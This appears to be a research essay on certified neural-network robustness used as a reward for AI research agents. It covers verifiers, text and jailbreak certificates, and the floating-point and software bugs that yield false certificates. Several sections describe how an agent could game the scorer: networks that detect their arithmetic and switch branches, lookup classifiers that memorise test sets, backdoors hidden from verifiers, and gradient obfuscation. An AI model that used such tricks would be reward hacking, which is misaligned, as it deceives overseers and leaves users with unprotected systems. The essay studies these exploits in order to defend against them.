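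Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns an image x into a clear example of another class. If a verifier certifies the label y at a radius above ε*(x), the ball of that radius around x contains an image x* that belongs to another class. The certificate therefore proves that the network wrongly labels x* as y.

A simplified version of the paper's theoretical model shows the effect on a reward. Each input is two numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true class. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign nearly always matches the first number's sign in the tidy data available for training and testing. Classifier P uses only the first number, and classifier Q uses only the second.

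- At ε = 0.4, neither number can change sign, so P earns the full reward and Q slightly less.
- At ε = 0.6, an attacker can change the sign of the first number. P earns nothing, while Q still earns almost everything.

At a radius of 0.6 instead of 0.4, a classifier that ignores the only relevant number in its input therefore earns a higher reward than one that uses it. An agent would treat the switch to that classifier as progress on a harder task.

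Real networks behaved similarly. On the images where the program had changed the class at ε = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. The sample is small, but training against larger radii consistently lowered agreement. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data raised agreement, though not to the undefended network's level.

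Certified training on digits commonly uses ε = 0.3, the radius in Jovanović and colleagues' comparison of bounds, so that benchmark probably rewards this fault in part. Photographs can usually be changed more before their class changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that l-infinity changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and that a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain. The usual 8/255 therefore seems acceptable for most photographs, but a scorer that doubled ε whenever agents did well would soon reach the point where the label changes. Before fixing ε, the reward's designer should pay people to try to change the class within the ball, and cap the rewarded radius below the point where they often succeed.

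A better norm would not entirely remove the problem. If a distance measure always placed two images of the same class closer together than two of different classes, one could classify any image by finding its nearest labelled example. Constructing such a measure is therefore at least as hard as solving the original task.

### Rotations, patches and moving cameras

An attacker who tilts a road sign makes large changes to pixel values, but only changes that a rotation can produce. Rotating a 32-by-32 photograph by one degree moves a pixel near the edge by about 0.28 of a pixel. Where black meets white, this can change the pixel's value by 0.28, or 71/255. An l-infinity certificate at 2/255 may therefore cover rotations of only about 0.03 degrees.

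A rotation depends only on its angle, so a verifier can do better by dividing the range of angles into short pieces, bounding each pixel's value over each piece, and certifying the pieces separately. If each piece is 0.029 degrees wide, no pixel's value differs by more than 2/255 from its value in the middle of the piece. Covering all rotations up to 10 degrees either way then requires about 700 certificates per photograph. By the earlier estimates, computing them all takes about 0.01 seconds with interval bounds and nine hours with a complete verifier at 47 seconds each.

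Camera motion is much harder, because a camera can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. With 700 pieces for each of these six movements, there would be about 10^17 combinations, so this method can cover only very small movements, or movement of one kind at a time. Moving the camera sideways also reveals surfaces that the original photograph doesn't show. The verifier needs a three-dimensional model of the scene to predict them, and errors in that model can invalidate the certificate.

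A voting scheme can give an exact guarantee against stickers and other patches. Suppose a photograph is 32 pixels wide and a classifier separately labels 32 vertical bands of it. Each band is four pixels wide and starts one pixel after the last, wrapping round at the edge. The most common label is the final answer. A patch five pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands. Switching one band's vote from the leading label to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so the answer is safe if the lead is more than 16 votes, whatever the attacker puts in the patch. But each vote uses only an eighth of the photograph, which lowers accuracy, and even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee against a patch 13 pixels wide.

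### Text has no small ball

Proofs would be especially useful for language models, because adaptive attacks have broken most of their defences. But an attacker who wants harmful instructions from a chatbot can type anything. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker who adds 20 tokens to a prompt has about 10^94 choices, and the new prompt needn't resemble the original.

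Early certificates for text avoided this by limiting the attacker to synonyms. *NLP Verification* (2024), which surveys the field, lists interval bounds as the first technique to carry over from images. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The verifier draws a box around the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, then computes intervals as usual. If ten words have five synonyms each, one proof covers 6^10 sentences, or about 60 million. Limiting the attacker to synonyms suits a classifier for film reviews but gives little protection against jailbreaks.

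Other work certifies a ball around the embeddings themselves. For the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) guarantees that the most likely next token stays the same for every set of embeddings in the ball. It uses zonotopes, which are like boxes but keep track of how values depend on each other. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses zonotopes to verify language models, and notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks.

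Users can only send tokens, though, and the embeddings of real sentences are isolated points. A ball small enough to verify may contain no sentence except the original, in which case the certificate shows no more than running the model once would. An agent could even make this more likely by spreading the embeddings further apart, much as it could shrink a radius by rescaling pixels.

#### Erasing tokens and checking the rest

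Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, found a way to cover all 10^94 suffixes with 21 checks. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that classifies prompts as safe or harmful:

1. Run the filter on the prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, and repeat until d tokens have gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

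If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is the original prompt, so it rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags the original. The share of harmful prompts it catches under attack is therefore at least the share the filter catches without an attack. The filter caught 92% of 520 unattacked prompts when it was the language model Llama 2, and 100% of 120 when it was a small trained classifier. Without erasing, a gradient attack with 12 added tokens reduced the small classifier's detection rate to zero.

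The same argument works if the attacker inserts one block of tokens anywhere in the prompt or scatters single tokens through it, but the number of versions grows. A 30-token input has 21 versions for a suffix of up to 20 tokens, 411 for a block of up to 20, and about 770,000 for six scattered tokens. The small classifier took 0.3 seconds per safe prompt with blocks of up to 30 tokens and 28 seconds with six scattered tokens.

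The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request until the filter misses it, or spreads it over several messages. It also applies only to the filter's verdict, not to the chatbot's reply.

The certified figure has another weakness as a reward. It doesn't depend on d, so an agent could claim protection against suffixes of any length without lowering its score. Claiming a longer suffix makes false alarms on safe prompts more likely, because the filter has to check more shortened versions of each prompt. For example, a few erasures turn "How do I kill a process?" into "How do I kill". With suffixes of up to 30 tokens, both filters still passed at least 97% of safe prompts, though ChatGPT had written those prompts. A filter that flags everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the scorer also needs hidden safe prompts and a minimum pass rate on them.

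#### Voting on incomplete prompts

Smoothing also has a version for text, which removes random tokens or alters random characters instead of adding Gaussian noise. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, randomly remove tokens from the user's part of the prompt, leave the fixed instructions intact, and rely on the answers to many such copies. The guarantee limits how many tokens the attacker may change, and it comes from counting. If each copy keeps k of n tokens and the attacker has changed r of them, the probability that a copy contains no changed token is

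C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With n = 100, k = 20 and r = 3, this is 51%. The attacker can then influence at most 49% of the votes, so a majority for refusal survives if it was above 99% to begin with. With four changed tokens, the attacker can influence 60%, and this argument guarantees nothing. Keeping only 5 tokens in each copy raises the limit to 12 changed tokens, but the model must then judge a 100-token prompt from five of them.

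Cheng and colleagues train the model to cope with such gaps. On Llama 3, they report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for character-level smoothing. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks. The guarantee covers only a limited number of changed tokens, and attackers' suffixes may be much longer than that.

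#### Limiting what the model can write

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, put the limit on the response, so the prompt can be anything. Their method, VALID, combines a general model L with a small guide model G trained only on the permitted topic. L proposes a response y of N tokens to the prompt x, and the system accepts it if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y).

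Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. G never sees the prompt, so an attacker cannot influence G(y). For every prompt x, the probability that the system returns y is therefore at most

T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

Suppose G gives each token of an off-topic response a probability of 0.01. With k = 2, T = 1 and a response of 20 tokens, the bound is (4 × 0.01)^20, or about 10^−28.

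This bound covers one exact response, and there are vast numbers of off-topic ones. Adding up the bounds for all forbidden 20-token responses gives about 10^12 times the probability that G writes any of them. To keep the total below 10^−9, that probability would have to be below 10^−21, which nobody could check by sampling. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the full sum is intractable and that nobody can list the forbidden set, so they certify a finite sample of off-topic responses.

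The paper gives the example of a system that answers ten requests per second and is allowed to produce a response from a given sample at most once a year. It suggests a bound of about 10^−9 for this. But the certificate limits the probability of each response separately, so if the sample contains 1,000 responses, the bounds together allow up to about 300 of them a year.

Even so, this is a guarantee against every possible prompt, which few methods offer. It suits a chatbot with a narrow subject better than a general assistant, because a guide that can write about chemistry may also assign a high probability to text about dangerous chemistry.

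*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful response of a fixed length to one given prompt. The bound does not cover changes to that prompt. Since nobody can list all harmful responses, the method relies on an oracle, such as a larger language model or human moderators, to decide which responses are harmful.

### The dispute over specifications

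Every guarantee about harmful text above depends on a filter, a guide model, a sample or a judge to define harm. There is a wider dispute about whether anyone can define harm better.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems of similar importance should meet standards at least as strict. Developers of systems above some level of risk or capability would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in the systems' safety. The proposal combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. Its proponents think that such guarantees are feasible and that systems that have them could remain competitive.

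The specification is the most contested part. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety for language models is too subjective and dependent on context to define formally, and that the attacker's options have no clear limit. For example, a model that repeats a harmful text the user has just supplied breaks a rule against harmful output, but this reveals no meaningful weakness. The paper concludes that there is "little hope to build defenses upon principled foundations". It also points out that robustness to small pixel changes, which is simple to specify, remains largely unsolved after a decade.

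One reply is that a specification doesn't have to capture harm exactly if it is strict enough. If an AI agent can only read a calendar, it can't transfer money, whatever an injected instruction tells it to do. Rando and colleagues mention a related view, that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain behaviour while an image classifier has to give the right answer in every context. Erase-and-check uses this difference, since it can reject too much and still avoid the harmful behaviour. The reply seems convincing where harm requires an action that software can recognize and block. It is much weaker where the harm is in what a text means, because a rule strict enough to stop every dangerous answer would also stop many useful ones.

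Another reply is to replace the specification with a trained judge. A proof can then show at most that the system's outputs pass the judge, and attackers can fool judges too. Rando and colleagues describe a defence that runs the evaluator's own judge on each response and blocks any the judge would reject, which gets a perfect score by definition. A research agent rewarded for that score would have a strong incentive to build this defence.

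Some researchers would accept layers of imperfect defences that make harm unlikely. That may be the best option for general chatbots, but such defences lack the lower bound that makes a certified reward attractive.

### Tasks worth certifying

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance scientific understanding work on well-defined subproblems, and the same advice applies to a certified reward. The threat model should match what the attacker can do, the correct answer should be the same for every input the threat model allows, and current verifiers should be able to cover a useful part of those inputs. A few kinds of task come close to meeting these conditions.

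- Controllers with few inputs fit best. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the 2026 competition take five numbers, so a proof can cover whole ranges of flight conditions instead of small balls around test cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's format can express safety constraints as well as robustness, and a new version can relate several networks to each other. A developer could require, for instance, that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and approaching head-on.
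- Models that write in a small formal language can also have a clear specification. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) examines a version of GPT-2 that turns a description of a part into a sequence of operations. This model got every test sequence right, but such a test doesn't reveal how often sampled outputs would break a rule. The method turns the model's token probabilities into a Markov chain, a map of possible states and the chances of moving between them. It then computes the share of inputs for which a stated rule holds with at least a chosen probability.
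- Filters for text that an attacker can only add to are suitable if the added text is short. The certificate covers one component, so the rest of the system still needs testing.
- Image classifiers at small radii are worth certifying mainly as a test of method. Few real attackers restrict themselves to 8/255, but a network that fails inside this ball has a clear defect.

General resistance to jailbreaks does not belong on this list, nor does recognition of objects that an attacker can repaint or cover. For those tasks, it seems better to reward agents for defences that survive new attacks the agents could not see in advance, and to treat the score as an upper bound on robustness.

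## Rounding errors that produce false certificates

Proofs of robustness use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Most networks run in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, while double precision keeps 53. This rounding can make a certificate false for the photograph and radius it covers.

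The sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is a simple example. Its true value is 1. Between 2^24 (16,777,216) and 2^25, single precision can represent only even numbers, so the computer rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24. Subtracting 2^24 then gives 0. Double precision can store 2^24 + 1 exactly, so it gives 1.

Such errors can break a guarantee in three places:

- The verifier's own arithmetic. A verifier that evaluates this sum in single precision gets 0. If the missing 1 was the amount by which an attacker can raise a rival class's score, the verifier may certify a photograph that isn't robust.
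- The network's execution. A verifier with perfect arithmetic gets 1, which is correct for the network's formula. The network itself, running in single precision, gets 0.
- The order of operations. A machine that computes 2^24 − 2^24 first and then adds 1 gets 1 even in single precision. Graphics cards split long sums among many processors, so the order depends on the chip and the software library.

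In the inequality R(f) ≤ T(f), f is a single function. With rounding, one file of weights defines the formula in real numbers and a slightly different function for each combination of machine, library and precision. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and NNV, three of the top five tools in the 2026 competition, among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

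### Normally trained networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for false certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They trained two small networks on adversarial examples, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, and selected 32 certified images for each.

1. Darken the image until it is barely robust. They looked for two brightness levels less than one part in ten million apart, where MIPVerify certified the brighter copy and rejected the darker one.
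2. Use the verifier to find the image in the certified copy's ball with the smallest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Add tiny random changes to patches of that image, and keep those that lower the margin when the real network runs. After up to 1,000 rounds, rounding errors may push the margin below zero.

They repeated this for five ways PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, can compute a convolution. All five correctly implement the same formula.

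| Implementation | False certificates, digits (of 32) | False certificates, CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method is fast but has larger rounding errors, and it did worst on both datasets. An engineer who switches to it for speed therefore makes false certificates more likely without changing the weights.

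Jia and Rinard had adjusted each test image until it lay at the edge of robustness. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, started from unaltered images and adjusted the radius instead. They changed an image of a digit in small steps until the network's answer flipped, measured the length of the change, and tested whether a verifier would certify exactly that radius. A sound verifier must not, because the altered image is a known adversarial example within that radius.

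A mixed-integer verifier certified 1,531 of 9,671 such cases (16%) for a normally trained network with 100 hidden neurons. It certified 61% for a network whose hidden weights and biases had to be non-negative. β-CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, certified 53 of 2,078 cases (2.6%) on a network with one hidden neuron.

Some of these cases may come from errors in measuring the attack rather than from the verifier, because the computer also rounds the length of the change. Jin and colleagues tested this on linear classifiers, for which a short formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. On randomly generated classifiers, about half the attacks succeeded when the researchers measured the length with ordinary arithmetic, and about 5% when they used a guaranteed upper limit on it. For classifiers trained to separate pairs of digits, the highest success rate fell from 23% to 0.16%.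 They didn't repeat the neural-network tests with the upper limit, so the 16% is probably too high.

Jin and colleagues also attacked randomized smoothing and reported success rates of up to 21%, though much of this was probably sampling noise. The 21% comes from votes over only 100 noisy copies, and the attack tried 1,000 candidates per digit, so some votes near the boundary would be wrong by chance. With 10,000 copies and the same noise level, the rate fell to 4.8%. They acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the failure probability that smoothing allows.

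A scorer fixes both the photographs and ε in advance, so an agent can't adjust either. An ordinary photograph gets a false certificate only if its nearest adversarial example lies almost exactly at distance ε. If these distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the verifier overstates them by 0.00001, about one photograph in 100,000 gets a false certificate, which is far too few to matter for a reward.

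### Networks built to mislead a verifier

The numbers change when someone chooses the weights. Jia and Rinard considered a buyer who runs a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier. With a certified reward, the scorer is in the same position as the buyer, and the agent is the supplier.

CROWN seemed safer than MIPVerify at first, because its bounds are loose enough to absorb small rounding errors. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard then built a network specifically to mislead it:

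1. Several layers of weighted sums lead to one neuron, u, which ends in a ReLU. All the earlier ReLUs stay on throughout the ball, so they have no effect.
2. The bias of u is as high as it can be while u stays at zero throughout the ball, according to the formula.
3. The network compares u with a constant score of 10^−7. Since u is always zero, the constant always wins, and CROWN certifies the input.

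To save time, CROWN merges the layers before u into one. The running network computes them one after another, with different rounding errors. On some inputs in the ball, these errors lift u above 10^−7, and the answer changes. Jia and Rinard found such inputs for all five implementations. A score of 10^−7 looks suspicious, but they showed that a supplier can make the scores look normal by multiplying them by 10^7 and cutting them off at ±2. The supplier can also hide the large factor by spreading it over several layers that each multiply by 10.

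Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited rounding inside the verifier. They added a backdoor to a network, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input switches on, and the complete verifier missed it. A small quantity can be lost when it is added to a large one, as in 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. If the trigger's effect is lost in the solver's arithmetic but not in the network's, the solver can wrongly report that no input in the ball changes the answer.

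#### Smoothing and the last few digits

Smoothing might seem immune, since its scorer only counts answers. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that the noisy copies themselves contain a clue. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value a, it rounds the result, and the last few digits can reveal whether the result could have started from a. Their test for a noisy value v is whether

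(v − a) + a = v.

This is always true with real numbers, but it can fail on a computer that keeps three significant digits, for example when a = 0.824 and the noise is 0.0123.

- If the pixel was 0.824, the noisy value is 0.8363, which rounds to 0.836. Subtracting 0.824 gives 0.012, and adding it back gives 0.836, so the test passes.
- If the pixel was 0, the noisy value is 0.0123. Subtracting 0.824 gives −0.8117, which rounds to −0.812. Adding 0.824 gives 0.012 instead of 0.0123, so the test fails.

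Voráček and Hein used this test as a classifier with a single input. At the input a = 210/255 with σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies passed, and a simple confidence bound gave a certified radius of 1.26. The standard bound would have given 1.9. An input of 0 is 0.82 away, well inside the certified radius, but only 46% of its noisy copies passed, so the smoothed classifier gave the other answer.

For photographs, they required all 3,072 values to pass. With σ = 1, the classifier recognised its stored photograph in almost every noisy copy and received a certified radius of 3.81, the maximum possible with 100,000 samples. They then raised 512 randomly chosen values by one brightness step each, a change with an l2 length below 0.09. The classifier then recognised the photograph in at most 20% of noisy copies.

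The smoothing theorem relies on the noisy copies of two nearby photographs overlapping heavily, but in floating point they hardly overlap. Voráček and Hein estimate that a typical CIFAR-10 photograph has a neighbour, differing by at most 2/255 in each value, that could have produced only about 2 in 10 million of its noisy copies. Even if the classifier votes on 100,000 noisy copies of the original, usually none of them could have come from the neighbour.

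One of their classifiers stores 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with the ten classes merged into two. Standard smoothing certifies all 1,000 at radius 3, although every one has an adversarial example within distance 1. A company could combine this classifier with an ordinary one that takes over whenever the vote is not lopsided. The combined classifier would behave normally on new photographs but receive false certificates on the test set. The lookup classifier described earlier, by contrast, received true certificates at a small radius.

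Hiding the test photographs blocks this version of the attack. But an original pixel can only have one of 256 values, and the last digits of its noisy value eliminate some of them. A network might use this to remove part of the noise from photographs it has never seen, and so get radii that the theorem no longer supports. Voráček and Hein did not test this.

#### Networks that detect where they run

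Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of their deployment environment, such as the precision or order of the arithmetic, and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. The researchers distinguish soundness for a network's formula from soundness for the deployed network. Interval analysis with careful rounding is sound for the formula, because its interval always contains the exact value, but that interval may leave out the value that the deployed network computes.

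Such a network might use a simple switch, d = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, computed from constants. The value of d is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in single precision. The network has a robust branch and a fragile branch. It subtracts a huge number times (1 − d) from the input to every ReLU in the robust branch, and the same number times d from the input to every ReLU in the fragile one. This turns off every ReLU in one branch, so only the other affects the answer. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic certifies the robust branch, while the deployed network runs the fragile one.

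A verifier that works in double precision and rounds every interval outwards would still find that d is exactly 1. A verifier that performed the deployed network's operations in the same order and in single precision would get an interval from 0 to 2 and have to consider both branches, but its result would apply only to machines that use that order and precision.

### Murray's three searches

Lipschitz certification usually overestimates how fast a network's outputs can change, so it might be expected to tolerate rounding better than a complete verifier. Murray tested this in 2026 on a certifier that Tobler, Syeda and Murray had formally proved correct for real arithmetic. The certifier computes everything in exact fractions, so its own arithmetic introduces no rounding, and any false certificate has to come from the way the network runs.

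The tests used three single-precision networks, trained on handwritten digits, on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10. Murray first tested whether false certificates exist. The search used a standard attack to move a test image across the decision boundary, then repeatedly halved the distance between the two sides until it had two almost identical images, one on each side. It stopped after finding 30 false certificates for each network. In single precision, their radii ranged from about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6, far too small to matter in practice. In half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, they ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.009.

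Increasing the Lipschitz constant L cannot prevent these errors. The bound L · ε shrinks to zero as ε does, but rounding can change the margin by a fixed amount between two inputs that are as close together as the computer can represent.

Murray then searched for false certificates under the conditions a real user would face and found none on any of the three networks. The search used unmodified test images, with l2 radii of 0.3 for digits, 0.25 for clothing and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. It ran PGD five times on every certified image, for 200 steps each time, rounded every candidate to whole brightness levels and classified it with the single-precision network.

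Rounding can produce a false certificate only if the errors in the two margins together exceed the amount by which the image passed the Lipschitz check plus the amount by which that check overestimates the possible fall in the margin. In normally trained networks, the rounding errors are tiny and most images pass the check comfortably. But the certifier never measures the rounding errors, so it can't detect when they are large enough to make a certificate false.

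#### Adding a million and taking it away

In the third search, Murray changed the weights, which for the digit network meant adding a bias of 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and a bias to the output layer that cancels its effect. In real arithmetic, this hardly changes the network's answers. The small change occurs because the large bias turns on every ReLU in that layer that would otherwise be off.

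In single precision, numbers close to one million are 1/16 apart. A neuron that should output 2.34 now outputs 1,000,002.34, which the computer rounds to 1,000,002.3125. The output layer multiplies 128 such numbers by its weights and adds the results, rounding the large running total after each step. The final bias removes the million but not the accumulated errors. Murray estimates that the gap between the network's real and computed outputs grew by about six orders of magnitude.

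Adding a constant doesn't affect how fast a function changes, so the Lipschitz constant stays the same. The certifier therefore issued almost the same certificates as before, 9,549 on 10,000 test images. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. Murray then repeated the PGD search at the standard radii.

| Network | Added bias | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,000,000 | 24 | 0.25% |
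| Fashion MNIST | 3,000,000 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000,000 | 370 | 7.9% |

The clothing and CIFAR-10 networks each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The true counts may be higher, because PGD may have missed some adversarial examples. Murray rechecked every pair of images in exact arithmetic. Both images in each pair use whole brightness steps, so a scorer couldn't prevent the problem by accepting only valid 8-bit images. Murray's rounding-aware certifier rejected all of these cases and certified nothing on the altered networks.

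### What an agent could gain

In these tests, normally trained networks received false certificates only when someone chose the image or the radius to cause the error. When someone could choose the weights, false certificates appeared on ordinary images at standard radii. A research agent submits the weights, so it has the control required for the second kind of attack.

Not every such attack raises the agent's reward. Murray's bias made existing certificates false without creating new ones. The digit network had about 9,574 certified images before the change and 9,549 after it. Adding the bias therefore wouldn't help an agent optimizing only for a higher score, but it would help one trying to pass certification while leaving the deployed network weaker than its score suggests.

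Agents can earn more reward from constructions that exploit the scorer's own calculation. If an agent can make a verifier miss the inputs that change the network's answer, as Zombori and colleagues did, it can earn certificates for a network that isn't robust even in exact arithmetic. The smoothing construction scored 100% at a radius where ordinary networks certify very few photographs, but only because it stored the test set.

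An agent could also increase its reward by using a switch between two branches to separate accuracy from certification. Suppose the scorer requires 80% ordinary accuracy, measured by running the network, and rewards certificates at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The certified CNN-7 networks described earlier reach only about 57% ordinary accuracy, and a network without the switch would probably have to give up many of its certificates to reach 80%. With the switch, the fragile branch passes the accuracy test and the robust branch gets about as many certificates as CNN-7. The agent avoids the loss of accuracy that is the main drawback of certified training, but users get a network with no certified protection.

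The staged scorer described earlier would partly protect against this, because its initial PGD attack runs the real network. PGD would break the fragile branch, and the agent would lose those certificates. But the agent could then make the branch's gradients useless to PGD, and its reward would again depend on whether an attack succeeds.

Reducing every certified radius by a small fixed amount doesn't prevent false certificates either. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was wrong by up to about 1,000. The radius was above 10^16, so the relative error was tiny, but the example shows that no fixed allowance covers every network. An agent can make the errors larger by choosing larger constants, as Murray did.

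### Whether optimization alone would find these errors

All the attacks above came from people who set out to exploit rounding. None of these studies tested whether an agent trying only to raise a certified score would unintentionally build a network that exploits rounding errors.

Ordinary training seems unlikely to find a network that gets false certificates through rounding errors. Machine-learning libraries compute gradients as if rounding didn't happen, so gradient descent doesn't steer towards larger rounding errors. An agent that compares finished networks could still select for these errors, but normal networks give it few to choose from. Voráček and Hein certified 500 photographs with standard smoothing and with a version that handles rounding correctly. At every noise level and radius, the two scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, or two photographs, and neither version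 was consistently higher. Accidental errors do occur in other verifiers. Jia and Rinard cite reports that MIPVerify and an older tool, Reluplex, occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks that weren't designed to cause errors.

However, search methods that don't use gradients can respond to rounding directly. OpenAI reported in 2017 that one such method, evolution strategies, had found weights that exploited the rounding of extremely small numbers to zero. The network consisted only of weighted sums, so its formula was linear, but it classified handwritten digits better than the same network trained with gradients. An agent might also switch to half precision just to save time or memory. In Murray's tests, the largest radius with a false certificate was several thousand times larger in half precision than in single precision.

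An agent may not need to discover these attacks, because they are already published. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied read the literature before proposing a method, and Voráček and Hein's one-dimensional example takes about ten lines of code. Whether an agent would use such an attack probably depends more on how it treats known loopholes than on how hard it searches.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could reward agents based on scores from a certifier that assumes real arithmetic, let them set weights, constants and precision freely, and score every submission again with a certifier that accounts for rounding. The second score is normally somewhat lower, because a certifier that bounds rounding errors rejects some valid certificates. If the gap widened as the agents raised the first score, the researchers could search for adversarial examples near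 the photographs that only the first certifier certified, and read the agents' notes to see whether they had exploited rounding on purpose.

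## Verifier bugs, tampering and independent checking

A verifier can also issue false certificates because of an ordinary programming mistake. Such mistakes are hard to notice because nobody knows in advance which inputs are robust. Developers usually run several verifiers on the same cases, but this exposes a false "robust" verdict only if another tool finds an adversarial example. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 verification competition, in which the verifier Marabou certified every case in a benchmark of small vision transformers and no competing tool could refute any of them. The organizers later found that the result was unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

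### Planted adversarial examples

*SoundnessBench* provides test cases with a known answer, using networks that contain planted adversarial examples. These have to be hidden from PGD, because most verifiers attack first and would otherwise find them before attempting a proof. Zhou and colleagues trained the networks as follows:

1. Generate random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and give each one of two labels.
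2. For half of the inputs, pick a point near a corner of the ball, where every number has moved by 98% to 100% of ε. The network should give this point the wrong label.
3. Add a loss that raises the wrong label's score at the planted point until it leads by 0.01, and then stops. Without this limit, hardly any planted points stayed hidden.
4. Add adversarial training, which removes the adversarial examples that PGD can find. Each round also reuses attacks from the previous 300 rounds, because fixing one weak point tends to reopen older ones.

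They then discarded every planted point that AutoAttack or a very long PGD attack (1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps) could find. This left 206 planted examples in 26 small networks. These networks are obfuscated defences by the earlier definition, since the attacks fail on all 206 inputs even though none is robust. They have very small misclassified regions rather than spoiled gradients. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, in balls of radius 0.5 and 0.2.

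| Verifier | False certificates | Affected networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, two settings | 10 and 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, two settings | 10 and 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh units, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The last two verifiers could not process the vision transformers, so part of the benchmark did not test them.

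α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which had a mistake in its treatment of average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. If the windows overlapped, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have fixed the mistake. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. A scorer that required α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to agree would have accepted false certificates from both.

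An agent could have exploited this bug without knowing about it. On the benchmark inputs without planted examples, α,β-CROWN under one setting certified 75% of cases for the average-pooling networks and at most 55% for any other design. An agent comparing designs by certified accuracy would have chosen average pooling. Rounding errors rarely affect a normal network's score, but a bug in one type of layer can raise the score of every network that uses that layer.

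Passing *SoundnessBench* is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to test whether the benchmark would detect the bugs. In one test, the verifiers skipped a random share of the subproblems in branch and bound, and the benchmark exposed false certificates only when that share was at least 38%. In another, the verifiers shrank the ball and the bounds inside the network, and the benchmark detected the bug only when the reduction was at least 26%. The planted cases are so hard that a slightly broken verifier usually runs out of time before it reaches a wrong answer.

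### Errors in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list the number of incorrect results in the main track of the 2026 competition, counting false "robust" verdicts and invalid counterexamples together. An invalid counterexample is much less harmful to a reward than a false "robust" verdict, since it can only make the agent lose a certificate.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where most of them occurred |
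|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on a sentence-classification benchmark |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on the same benchmark, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks that encode logical formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted images of digits |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | Networks that encode logical formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

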